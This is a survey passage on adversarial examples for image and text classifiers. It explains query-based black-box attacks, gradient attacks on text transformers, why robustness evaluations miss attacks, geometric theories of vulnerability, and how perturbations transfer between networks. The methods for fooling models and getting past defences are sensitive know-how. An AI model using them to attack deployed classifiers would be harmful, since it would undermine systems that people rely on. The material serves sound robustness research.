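Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, did this with far fewer queries by changing all the pixels at once. They add a random pattern to the image, subtract the same pattern from it, and compare the two probabilities for the label they want. The difference gives the slope along that pattern. Averaging many patterns, each weighted by its slope, gives a rough gradient, which they use for projected gradient steps. A rough gradient is enough because the attack uses only the sign of each coordinate,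 and not all the signs need to be right. *Prior Convictions* (2018) found that getting 20% of the coordinates right was enough to cause errors on more than 60% of images.

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked classifiers that return less information. When a classifier returns only the top label and its probability, they start with an image that already has the wrong label and move it towards the original in small steps, keeping that label on top. When it returns only the label, they add random noise to the current image many times and use the share of copies that keep the wrong label in place of a probability. They tested all three attacks on an ImageNet network, with randomly chosen wrong labels and an L∞ budget of 0.05.

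| What the attacker receives | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all labels | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

One commercial service at the time charged about $2.40 per thousand queries, so the median attack would have cost less than $30 with full probabilities and about $6,500 with labels alone. Hiding the probabilities therefore made attacks more expensive but did not prevent them.

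Some attacks do not estimate a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes square blocks of the image at random positions and keeps the changes that help mislead the network. On ImageNet, its untargeted version needed about a third to a half of the queries that the best earlier L∞ method used. Square Attack sometimes beat attacks with full access to the weights. Attackers can also avoid most queries by computing the perturbation on a source network of their own.

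### Why text is harder

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. A language model reads text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The gradient shows which way to move an embedding, but the result usually doesn't match the embedding of any token. Trying every combination of replacements is also infeasible, because a 20-token sentence with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about a million ways to replace one token and about 475 billion ways to replace two.

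The size of a change to text is also hard to measure. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) point out in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* that inserting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The number of changed tokens is therefore a poor guide to whether the correct label is still the same.

Guo and colleagues make the problem continuous by giving each position in the text a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, so gradient steps can adjust the probabilities smoothly. Extra loss terms penalise unnatural wording and changes of meaning. The researchers then sample actual tokens from the probabilities and check whether the model misclassifies the text. The attack cut the accuracy of a news-topic classifier from 94.2% to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% for an earlier word-replacement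 attack. Other networks judged whether the meaning had stayed the same, so some altered stories may no longer fit their original label.

Converting the averages back into real tokens can weaken the attack. *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (2023) reduces this effect by fixing the tokens in stages and adjusting those not yet fixed to compensate.

### When an attack fails

A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled on that input, since anyone can run the network on the altered image to check. If an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the perturbation budget or the search missed one.

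A search can easily miss adversarial examples that exist, as happened with an early defence called defensive distillation. It trains a network so that the raw scores it converts into probabilities become about 100 times larger. The probabilities then sit so close to 0 and 1 that a computer rounds the gradient of the loss to zero, and attacks that follow this gradient stop changing the image. The success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner used the raw scores instead of the probabilities and succeeded on every image they tried.

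In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) devised a test for the attacks used to evaluate defences. They retrain only the last layer of a defended network, so that it separates points well inside the perturbation budget from a few points on the budget's edge. The edge points are then adversarial examples by construction, so an adequate attack should find one. The attacks used in the original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks.

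According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), running a well-known set of attacks with its standard settings is not enough either, because the designers tuned those attacks against older defences. The guide calls for adaptive attacks, which testers design with knowledge of the particular defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives an example on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. A standard suite of attacks succeeded on 52% of images, and an adaptive attack succeeded on more than 85%.

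Testers can also check a gradient attack by running a second attack that uses no gradients, as *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) does for a model that controls a robot arm. If the two attacks agree, a problem with the gradients is less likely, but both could still miss the same adversarial example. Only a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget can rule that out.

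## Why can so small a change move a network's output so far?

Gradient methods find harmful perturbations but do not explain why such small ones exist. Researchers have proposed explanations based on how a network adds up its inputs, where its decision boundary lies, the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and how many parameters a smooth function needs.

### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Suppose a score depends on n inputs, the gradient entries have an average absolute size m, and the attacker may change each input by ε. Moving every input in the harmful direction then shifts the score by about εmn. For a digit with 784 pixels, m = 0.02 and ε = 0.1:

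- aligned signs shift the score by 784 × 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 1.57;
- random signs typically shift it by √784 × 0.02 × 0.1 ≈ 0.056, if all the gradient entries are equally large.

Random contributions mostly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of n. The ratio between the two shifts is √784, or 28. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels it would be 388.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but many of their units are nearly linear because such units are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues altered an image of a digit step by step along the sign direction and plotted the scores for the ten labels. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. They also tested a network of radial basis functions, whose units respond only near a learned point. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits at ε = 0.25, but its average confidence in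 its mistakes was only 1.2%. Such networks also generalise poorly.

The same experiments count against another explanation, that adversarial examples come from quirks of individual networks. If they did, averaging several networks should remove them, but a group of twelve networks still misclassified 91.1% of digits altered to fool the whole group.

Tanay and Griffin objected that the score also grows with the number of pixels. If pixel values and weights stay similar as the image gets larger, the score and the attacker's shift grow in proportion. To test this, they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both amount to a root-mean-square change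 of about 0.16 per pixel, so the attack was no harder to see in the larger images, which had fifty times as many pixels.

They also built a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In each image of 100 by 100 pixels, the left half was random noise and the right half was either all black or all white. The classifier learned to ignore the left half and give every pixel in the right half equal weight. An attacker can change its answer only by shifting the right half to grey or further toward the opposite colour, which a person would notice.

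These objections don't undermine the comparison with random noise. Linearity explains why an aligned change moves the output far more than noise of the same size, but not why the correct label's lead is small enough for a faint change to overcome.

### A boundary that tilts towards the data

Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is +1 or −1 and gives the class, and x₂ is always 0. A classifier with the score x₁ and another with the score x₁ + 10x₂ both label every input correctly. The first classifier's boundary is at distance 1 from the data, and the second's is at distance 1/√101, or about 0.1. An attacker can exploit x₂ because it never varies in real inputs, and for the same reason the two classifiers give identical results on an ordinary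 test.

The effect persists even if the data vary slightly in the second direction. With a variance of 1 in the first direction and one-millionth in the second, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of inputs.

Training can tilt a boundary when it uses low-variance directions to fit chance patterns in the training set. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments with linear classifiers, a weak penalty on large weights led to strong adversarial examples, and a suitable penalty avoided the strongest ones. These experiments do not establish that deep networks fail for the same reason. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks with the conjecture that adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs) removes the tilt.

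### Nearly everything is close to the boundary in high dimensions

On a globe of radius 1, a polar cap covering 1% of the surface begins 0.98 above the equator. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, almost all the surface lies near the equator, and a cap covering 1% of it begins only about 0.10 above the equator. Because of this effect, which mathematicians call concentration of measure, a region holding even a small share of the data can be close to nearly all the rest.

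Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a network on artificial data to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. The spheres had radii of 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. The researchers then searched for errors with a gradient attack that kept each point on its own sphere, so the correct label could not change. On the inner sphere, the nearest error they found was on average 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

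They also proved a limit that applies to any classifier of these points. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single cap, and the formula estimates the distance to that cap. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of about 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million allows about 0.23. The proof assumes that the points are spread evenly over the sphere and that the classifier makes some errors. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the bound to other concentrated distributions.

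A classifier can separate the two spheres without error. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network of squared terms that reached a perfect solution when it saw new points throughout training. When trained on only a million points, the same network had adversarial examples. Even when they started it from a perfect solution, further training produced adversarial examples within 1,000 steps, because the training loss measures average performance rather than the worst case.

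Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a related theorem for images whose pixels lie between 0 and 1. It assumes that the classifier assigns a given class to at most half of all possible images and that the probability density of that class never exceeds some number U. A random image from the class is then either misclassified or within L2 distance ε of an image with a different label, with probability at least

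1 − U · e^(−2πε²) / (2πε)

If the class were spread evenly over all possible images, U would be 1, and ε = 1 would give a probability of 99.97%. A distance of 1 is short for a 28-by-28 image, since opposite corners of the space are 28 apart. Real classes are much more concentrated. If every pixel varied over only half its range, U would be at least 2⁷⁸⁴, and the formula would give no guarantee until ε reached about 9.3.

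The theorem also counts any change in the classifier's label, even if the correct label has changed too. It therefore applies equally to a person who must label every possible image.

### Why dimension alone is not enough

People and adversarially trained networks receive the same pixels as ordinary networks but make fewer errors on altered images (Sharif et al.; Mądry et al.). The number of input dimensions therefore does not by itself determine how easily a small change causes an error.

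Shafahi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a thought experiment. Replacing each pixel of a digit with a b-by-b block of identical pixels multiplies the number of dimensions by b². They proved that the perturbation needed to fool every possible classifier grows by a factor of b, as does the L2 length of the image. Yet networks trained in the ordinary way were easier to fool on the enlarged digits, which suggests a weakness in the training. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 colour values. The photograph classifiers were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, so the complexity of the images mattered more than their dimension.

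Gilmer and colleagues estimated how far errors could lie from real digits at a given error rate. They constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the digits but was an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The hypothetical region lay beyond a plane that cut across the direction in which digits vary most. A plane across a low-variance direction put errors only 0.084 away, although just 0.01% of digits fell beyond it. Boundary tilting would predict this difference between the two planes.

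### Errors under random noise

Networks also make mistakes when large random noise is added to an image. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used these mistakes to predict how close the nearest adversarial example should be. Suppose a linear classifier's boundary is at distance d from an image, and noise with standard deviation σ changes each pixel independently. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and it also has standard deviation σ. If a share μ of the noisy copies are misclassified, then

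d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.1 and an error rate of μ = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, noise of this strength has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54. A 1% error rate under this noise implies an adversarial perturbation more than 20 times shorter than the noise.

Ford and colleagues compared this prediction with the nearest errors that projected gradient descent could find for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. Most images fell close to the line for a linear classifier, but individual images could differ considerably. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error labelled "miniature poodle" at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

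A related theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for any classifier. If a classifier errs on a fraction μ of noisy images, and μ is below one half, then half of the noisy images lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For that median distance to reach 0.5 when σ is 0.1, the classifier must err on fewer than about three noisy images in ten million.

This link reduces two puzzles to one, but it does not explain why networks handle noise worse than people do. Not every kind of noise training helps, either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random changes of up to 0.25 per pixel, and the fast gradient sign method still caused error rates of 86% to 90%. Ford and colleagues trained networks on photographs with Gaussian noise and found that this increased the average distance to the nearest error, though less than adversarial training did.

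### Smooth functions need more parameters

A model with about n adjustable parameters can usually fit n training examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting them smoothly takes about d times as many, where d is the number of input dimensions. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. For a model with p parameters, and leaving out logarithmic factors,

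L is at least of order √(nd/p)

The MNIST training set has 60,000 images of 784 pixels. For a network with 60,000 parameters, the bound is of order 28, and it falls to order 1 only at about 47 million parameters.

To sketch the proof, suppose each label is randomly +1 or −1. In highly concentrated data, a smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, so the probability that it matches n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions. One of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

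The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise, that the model fits the training data more closely than the noise level, and that the inputs are concentrated in the required sense. Its conclusion may therefore not apply if training stops before the model fits the noise. Using an effective dimension lower than the number of pixels, Bubeck and Sellke also made a "highly speculative" estimate that a robust ImageNet classifier would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion.

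*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) proves the same bound for data with more frequent extreme values, provided that the number of parameters times a logarithmic factor is at most 61 times the number of training examples. For much larger models on such data, the guarantee can weaken to require only about n√d parameters for a smooth fit.

More parameters make a smooth fit possible, but training may not find one. Peter cites work in which a model with random, untrained features stayed fragile at every size.

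### Random networks and measured boundaries

Some of the sensitivity exists before any training. Daniely and Mehalel proved in February 2026 that, in random convolutional networks, a single gradient step is enough to flip the sign of the output with probability at least 0.95. They show that the output is at most some constant a in size, the gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Following the gradient for that distance therefore changes the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is enough to take it past zero.

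The third part means that the network is close to linear over the distance the attacker needs, as Goodfellow and colleagues proposed. The theorem excludes ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and are common in practice. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers ReLU networks using concentration of measure, but with larger perturbations. Both results are about networks with random weights, which haven't learned correct labels, so neither shows how much training increases or reduces this sensitivity.

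In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the decision boundaries of trained networks. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on until they had 50 directions. The table gives the accuracy of two networks of the same design when the attacker uses only the first or only the tenth direction.

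| L2 length of the change | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary network, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |

At a length of 0.25, even the tenth direction fooled the ordinary network on most images. Paiton and colleagues also sampled random mixtures of the directions and found that the distance to the boundary usually changed smoothly between them. This smoothness is evidence against isolated "pockets" of adversarial examples.

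Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and made it flatter, so a flat boundary is not harmful in itself. The distance and curvature depended much more on the training method than on the network's design or its accuracy on unaltered images, which again suggests that dimension does not determine the outcome.

### Which explanations predict transfer?

The linear explanation predicts transfer if separately trained networks learn similar weights, because a perturbation aligned with one network's gradient also points in a harmful direction for the other. Goodfellow and colleagues expected such networks to agree on the wrong label too. They altered digits to fool a deep network and tested them on a linear classifier and a radial-basis network. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same label 84.6% of the time. The corresponding figure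 for the radial-basis network was 54.3%. The researchers accepted that linearity did not explain every shared mistake. Linearity also cannot explain why the weights are similar, since two independently drawn random networks would have no reason to share a harmful direction.

The boundary tilting theory doesn't clearly predict whether two networks trained on similar data will have boundaries that tilt the same way. Their training sets share the same low-variance directions, but if the tilt comes from fitting chance patterns in a training set, the boundaries of networks trained on different examples should often tilt differently.

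Concentration of measure and the noise formula don't explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. They limit how far away the nearest error can be but not its direction, so two networks could have equally close errors in different places. The law of robustness doesn't explain transfer either, because it concerns the size of a model. Paiton and colleagues found that each network has many harmful directions, which leaves more room for overlap, but they did not test whether different networks share them.

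## How often does a perturbation made for one network fool another?

Published transfer rates range from almost zero to more than 90%. They depend on the size of the perturbation, the source network, and whether the attacker wants a particular wrong label.

The untargeted transfer rate is the share of altered images that the target network gets wrong. The targeted rate is the share that receive the label the attacker chose. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) counts an altered image only if both networks classified the original correctly and the alteration fooled the network it was made for, so that errors on unaltered images don't inflate the rates.

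*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reported the first extensive measurements on large networks. The team picked 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all classified correctly, altered each one to fool one network, and showed it to the other four. Depending on the pair of networks, 61% to 95% of the altered photographs also fooled the second network. The root-mean-square change was about 23 of 255 brightness steps. Changes of less than 2 steps still fooled the network they were made for but did not transfer well to the others.

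### The angle between two gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a rule for how much harm a transferred perturbation does. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and h the gradient of the source's loss. An attacker who sees only the source and has an L2 budget of ε moves the input along h:

δ = ε · h/‖h‖

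For a small perturbation, the target's loss rises by about δ·g. Substituting δ gives

rise ≈ ε · (h·g)/‖h‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knows the target's weights can set h = g, which makes the cosine 1. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer.

Suppose the budget is 0.5, the target's gradient has length 4, and the transferred perturbation has a cosine of 0.2 with that gradient. The loss rises by 0.5 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.4, a fifth of the 2.0 that an attacker with full knowledge of the target would achieve. In a 32 by 32 pixel colour photograph, which has 3,072 values, a random perturbation typically has a cosine of about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, with the gradient. It changes the loss by about 0.036, roughly an eleventh of the transferred perturbation's effect, and is as likely to lower the loss as to raise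 it. By the same rule, the attacker could make up for the transferred perturbation's poor alignment with a budget five times as large.

An L∞ budget leads to a similar rule. A gradient-sign step computed on the source raises the target's loss at pixels where the two networks' gradients have the same sign and lowers it where the signs differ. If the signs agree on pixels that account for 60% of the target's total absolute gradient, the loss rises by 60% − 40% = 20% of the white-box maximum.

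Transfer can work better in one direction than the other, partly because the length ‖g‖ depends only on the target, while the cosine is the same in both directions. In tests by Liu and colleagues, 95% of the images altered for VGG-16 fooled GoogLeNet, but only 81% of those altered for GoogLeNet fooled VGG-16.

In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied sets of models that perform almost equally well on the same task. They proved that, for linear classifiers, an attack on one model lowers a second model's score for the correct answer by exactly the attack budget times the length of the second model's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. If two other models have weight vectors of equal length, the attack lowers the score less for the model whose vector is at a wider angle to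 the attacked model's.

Liu and colleagues reported a finding that seems to contradict the rule. The gradients of different ImageNet networks were orthogonal, and they rejected the idea that aligned weights explain transfer between such networks. But a small cosine can still matter when there are many pixels. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a random direction typically has a cosine of only 0.0026 with the gradient. Two gradients with a cosine of 0.02 are about 89 degrees apart and look orthogonal, but the transferred perturbation would have nearly eight times the effect of noise of the same size. The straight-line approximation may also fail for perturbations as large as theirs. They found that the networks' decision boundaries were well aligned even though the gradients at the original images were not.

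### Attack directions that two networks share

A gradient gives one direction of attack, but many others may work almost as well. Tramèr and colleagues counted how many directions at right angles to one another raise the loss enough to cause an error.

Suppose the loss must rise by γ to cause an error. Under the straight-line approximation, a perturbation of length ε causes one if the cosine of its angle with the gradient g is at least α = γ/(ε‖g‖). By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared cosines for any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of them can cause an error. Tramèr and colleagues proved that this maximum can be reached, after rounding down, if the input has at least that many dimensions. In the example above, the perturbation made with full knowledge of the network raised the loss by 2.0. If a rise of 0.4 is enough for an error, α is 0.2 and there can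 be 25 perpendicular directions that cause one.

They applied the method to two pairs of networks trained on handwritten digits.

| | Fully connected networks | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions that fool the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
| Of these, directions that also fool the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random mixtures of the directions that fool the source | 99% | 80% |
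| Random mixtures of the directions that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

The often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions comes from the fully connected pair. The convolutional networks, which are closer in design to most image classifiers, shared only about two directions. The perturbations had an L2 length of 5, or about 0.18 per pixel, which is roughly three times the size that Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool a digit network directly.

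Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between the decision boundaries of different classifiers. Starting from an image of a digit, they moved in a straight line until each classifier changed its answer, using the adversarial direction, the direction of the nearest digit from another class, and a random direction. For most pairs of classifiers, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to either one. In the adversarial direction, a neural network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the digit and 0.32 from a second network's boundary. A perturbation slightly longer than needed to fool the first network will therefore often fool the second too.

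Szegedy and colleagues found that larger perturbations transferred far better. Tramèr and colleagues tried a linear programming method that could find smaller perturbations than a gradient step, but only 17% of them transferred, compared with 95% for the gradient step. Demontis and colleagues likewise recommend using the largest perturbation allowed to make the source model as confident as possible in its mistake.

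Some perturbations fool several classifiers without being made for any particular network. Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of 3s and 7s by an L2 distance of 4 along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. Accuracy fell from 98% to 39% for a linear classifier, from 99% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from almost 100% to 76% for a convolutional one.

They also built a case in which transfer fails. A linear classifier and a quadratic one, which can also use products of pairs of pixels, both learned to tell 3s from 7s with over 98% accuracy, and more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between them. The researchers then altered two pixels in the centre of every image so that they had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The sign of the pixels' product now distinguished the digits. The quadratic classifier relied on this product, which the linear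 classifier could not compute. An ordinary perturbation still easily fooled the linear classifier, and altering the centre pixels to flip the sign of their product easily fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other classifier. The task is artificial, but it proves that two accurate classifiers can both be easy to fool without sharing adversarial examples.

### Choosing or training a source network

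Biggio and colleagues trained their substitute PDF detector on sample files. In 2016, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues developed a way to train a substitute without a ready-made set of labelled examples. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the attacker generates synthetic inputs, sends them to the target, and trains the substitute to reproduce the labels the target returns. Papernot and colleagues used this approach against machine-learning services run by Amazon, Google and MetaMind. The tests used small images, and the attackers controlled the services' training data.

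Liu and colleagues attacked Clarifai.com, a commercial image classifier, without knowing its training data or what type of model it used. They computed perturbations on public ImageNet networks, whose labels differed from Clarifai's, and did not query the service to build a substitute. Some of the altered images misled the classifier.

The choice of source network also matters. Demontis and colleagues compared linear classifiers, neural networks and other models on digits, faces and Android malware. In the digit tests, they trained the source and target on separate sets of 5,900 images. Three quantities predicted how well attacks transferred: the size of the target's gradient, the cosine between the source's and target's gradients, and how much the source's loss at a given input changes when the attacker retrains the source on a fresh sample of data. The first two come from the rule above.

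This variability matters because the attacker searches for a perturbation that maximizes the source model's loss. If the loss has many local maxima, the one the attacker finds may exist only because of the particular training set, and the target's loss may have no maximum there. The maxima of a smoother loss are more likely to remain when the model is retrained on different data. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models, such as those with a stronger penalty on large weights, typically make better sources for this reason. Simpler models also tend to have smaller gradients, which makes them harder to attack as targets. These comparisons hold only between models of the same type.

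### Why a chosen label is harder to transfer

Targeted examples transfer less often than untargeted ones because the second network must give the attacker's chosen label, not just any wrong label. Liu and colleagues found that the chosen label almost never transferred when the examples were made with a single source network. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports that with a later attack, which adds momentum to its gradient steps, up to 87.9% of untargeted examples transferred to some networks, but at best about 20% of targeted ones did.

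Liu and colleagues improved targeted transfer by attacking several source networks at once. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, gives their objective as minimising

−log(α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + … + α_k p_k) + λ‖δ‖

where pᵢ is the probability that network i gives to the chosen label, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and λ sets the penalty on large perturbations. With this method, a large proportion of the targeted examples kept their chosen label on a network outside the group. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) gives the usual reason: an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another.

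The gradient rule shows how large the gain might be. Suppose the gradients of all the networks have equal length and every pair has a cosine of 0.2. When the attacker averages several gradients, the parts that the networks share add up and the rest partly cancel. The average of k gradients then has a cosine of

0.2 · √k / √(1 + 0.2(k − 1))

with the gradient of a new network. For four source networks this is 0.32, so the loss in the earlier example rises by 0.63 instead of 0.4. With twenty networks the cosine is 0.41, and it can never exceed 0.45. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few networks.

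In tests, perturbations made for a group of networks often fool other networks too. In *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022), perturbations made for four networks with an existing attack fooled three others 87% to 91% of the time. The 2019 study attacked four ordinarily trained networks, and its strongest method got past eight defences 82% of the time on average.

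### Source networks with a little robustness

Attackers can also improve transfer by using a source network that is slightly resistant to attack. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs at different L2 budgets, then attacked them and tested the altered images on ordinary networks. Untargeted transfer improved slightly and targeted transfer greatly. Both peaked when the source's training budget was about 1/16, far below the attack's budget of 2.

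The same researchers repeated the test on ImageNet later that year in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021). They chose a random wrong label for each of 1,000 photographs, then changed each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness steps to make the source network give that label. Every source network was a ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The table shows how often the target network gave the chosen label.

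| Target network | Ordinary source | Source trained at budget 0.1 | Source trained at budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet50v2 (convolutional) | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet121 (convolutional) | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT (transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP (transformer trained on images and captions) | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The first column also shows how far attack methods had advanced since 2016, when targeted examples made on a single network almost never transferred. Examples made on the ordinary network still almost never fooled the transformers, which have a different design, but those made on the slightly robust networks sometimes did.

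Springer and colleagues attribute the gain to features that many networks share. An ordinary network relies partly on fragile patterns that another network may not use. Adversarial training with a small budget stops the source network from using the most fragile ones, so an attack on it has to change more widely shared patterns. With a large budget, the source also stops using patterns that ordinary networks still depend on, so the attack does not change those patterns and transfer declines.

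They tested this explanation by rebuilding the CIFAR-10 test images. For each image, they recorded the features in a network's last hidden layer, then adjusted the pixels of an unrelated photograph until it produced nearly the same features. The rebuilt image should contain useful information about the original's label only through the features that this network uses. A separate, ordinary network correctly labelled 58.3% of the images rebuilt using an ordinary network, 83.7% of those rebuilt using a network trained at a budget of 1/32, and 56.3% of those rebuilt using one trained at a budget of 1. Of the three, the slightly robust network therefore shared the most features with the separate network.

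Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, tested the effect on more designs. They used four small networks to create perturbations and eight larger target networks to test them, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each. The untargeted attack could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness steps, while the adversarial training had used only 2. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 altered photographs, so lower figures mean better transfer.

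| Source | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

The robust sources did only slightly better against ordinary targets, in line with the small untargeted gain in the CIFAR-10 study, but were far more effective against adversarially trained targets. Awad and colleagues compare across the columns and conclude that robust networks are especially vulnerable to one another. That comparison is less reliable because the adversarially trained networks in their collection classified only 50% to 72% of unaltered photographs correctly.

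Springer and colleagues warn that wider use of adversarial training could give attackers better source networks. Attackers already have access to such networks, since the team used published ones for its ImageNet tests. More immediately, someone who tests an adversarially trained network only with examples made on ordinary networks will overestimate its resistance to transferred attacks.

### Whether one particular example will transfer

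A transfer rate is an average over many images, but an attacker with only one attempt needs to know whether a particular image will fool the target. Katzir and Elovici (2021) argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* that this is practically impossible to predict without seeing the target's weights.

Researchers trained one source network and 100 targets on CIFAR-10. All had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. They then made 100 adversarial examples from each of 100 photographs. On average, an example fooled 36% of the targets, and 23% of the targets gave it the same wrong label as the source. On handwritten digits, the figures were 8% and 2%. How many targets an example fooled depended heavily on the original image, and almost no example fooled them all.

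They then trained a second source that also differed only in its starting weights and repeated the attack with identical settings. For each target, they checked whether matching examples from the two sources had the same outcome. The outcomes matched in 80% of untargeted cases and 82% of targeted ones, but mostly because both examples failed. After the researchers excluded examples that fooled none of the targets, agreement fell to 27% and 14%. An attacker who knows everything about the target except its starting weights therefore can't rely on testing the attack against a copy first.

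Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is much less of a threat than many researchers believe, at least from attackers who can't risk failure. They argue that even an 80% chance of success would not be enough for someone trying to get past face recognition at an airport.

Their method probably understates how often and how predictably perturbations can transfer. It moves along the source's decision boundary and produces examples very close to it, so a slight difference in the target's boundary can decide whether an example works. Attackers can instead use larger perturbations and several source networks, and many can try again after a few failures. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* describes an attack that computes perturbations on 20 source networks and uses the target's replies to improve them. It produced successful targeted examples after an average of three queries.

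## Why do separately trained networks share the same weaknesses?

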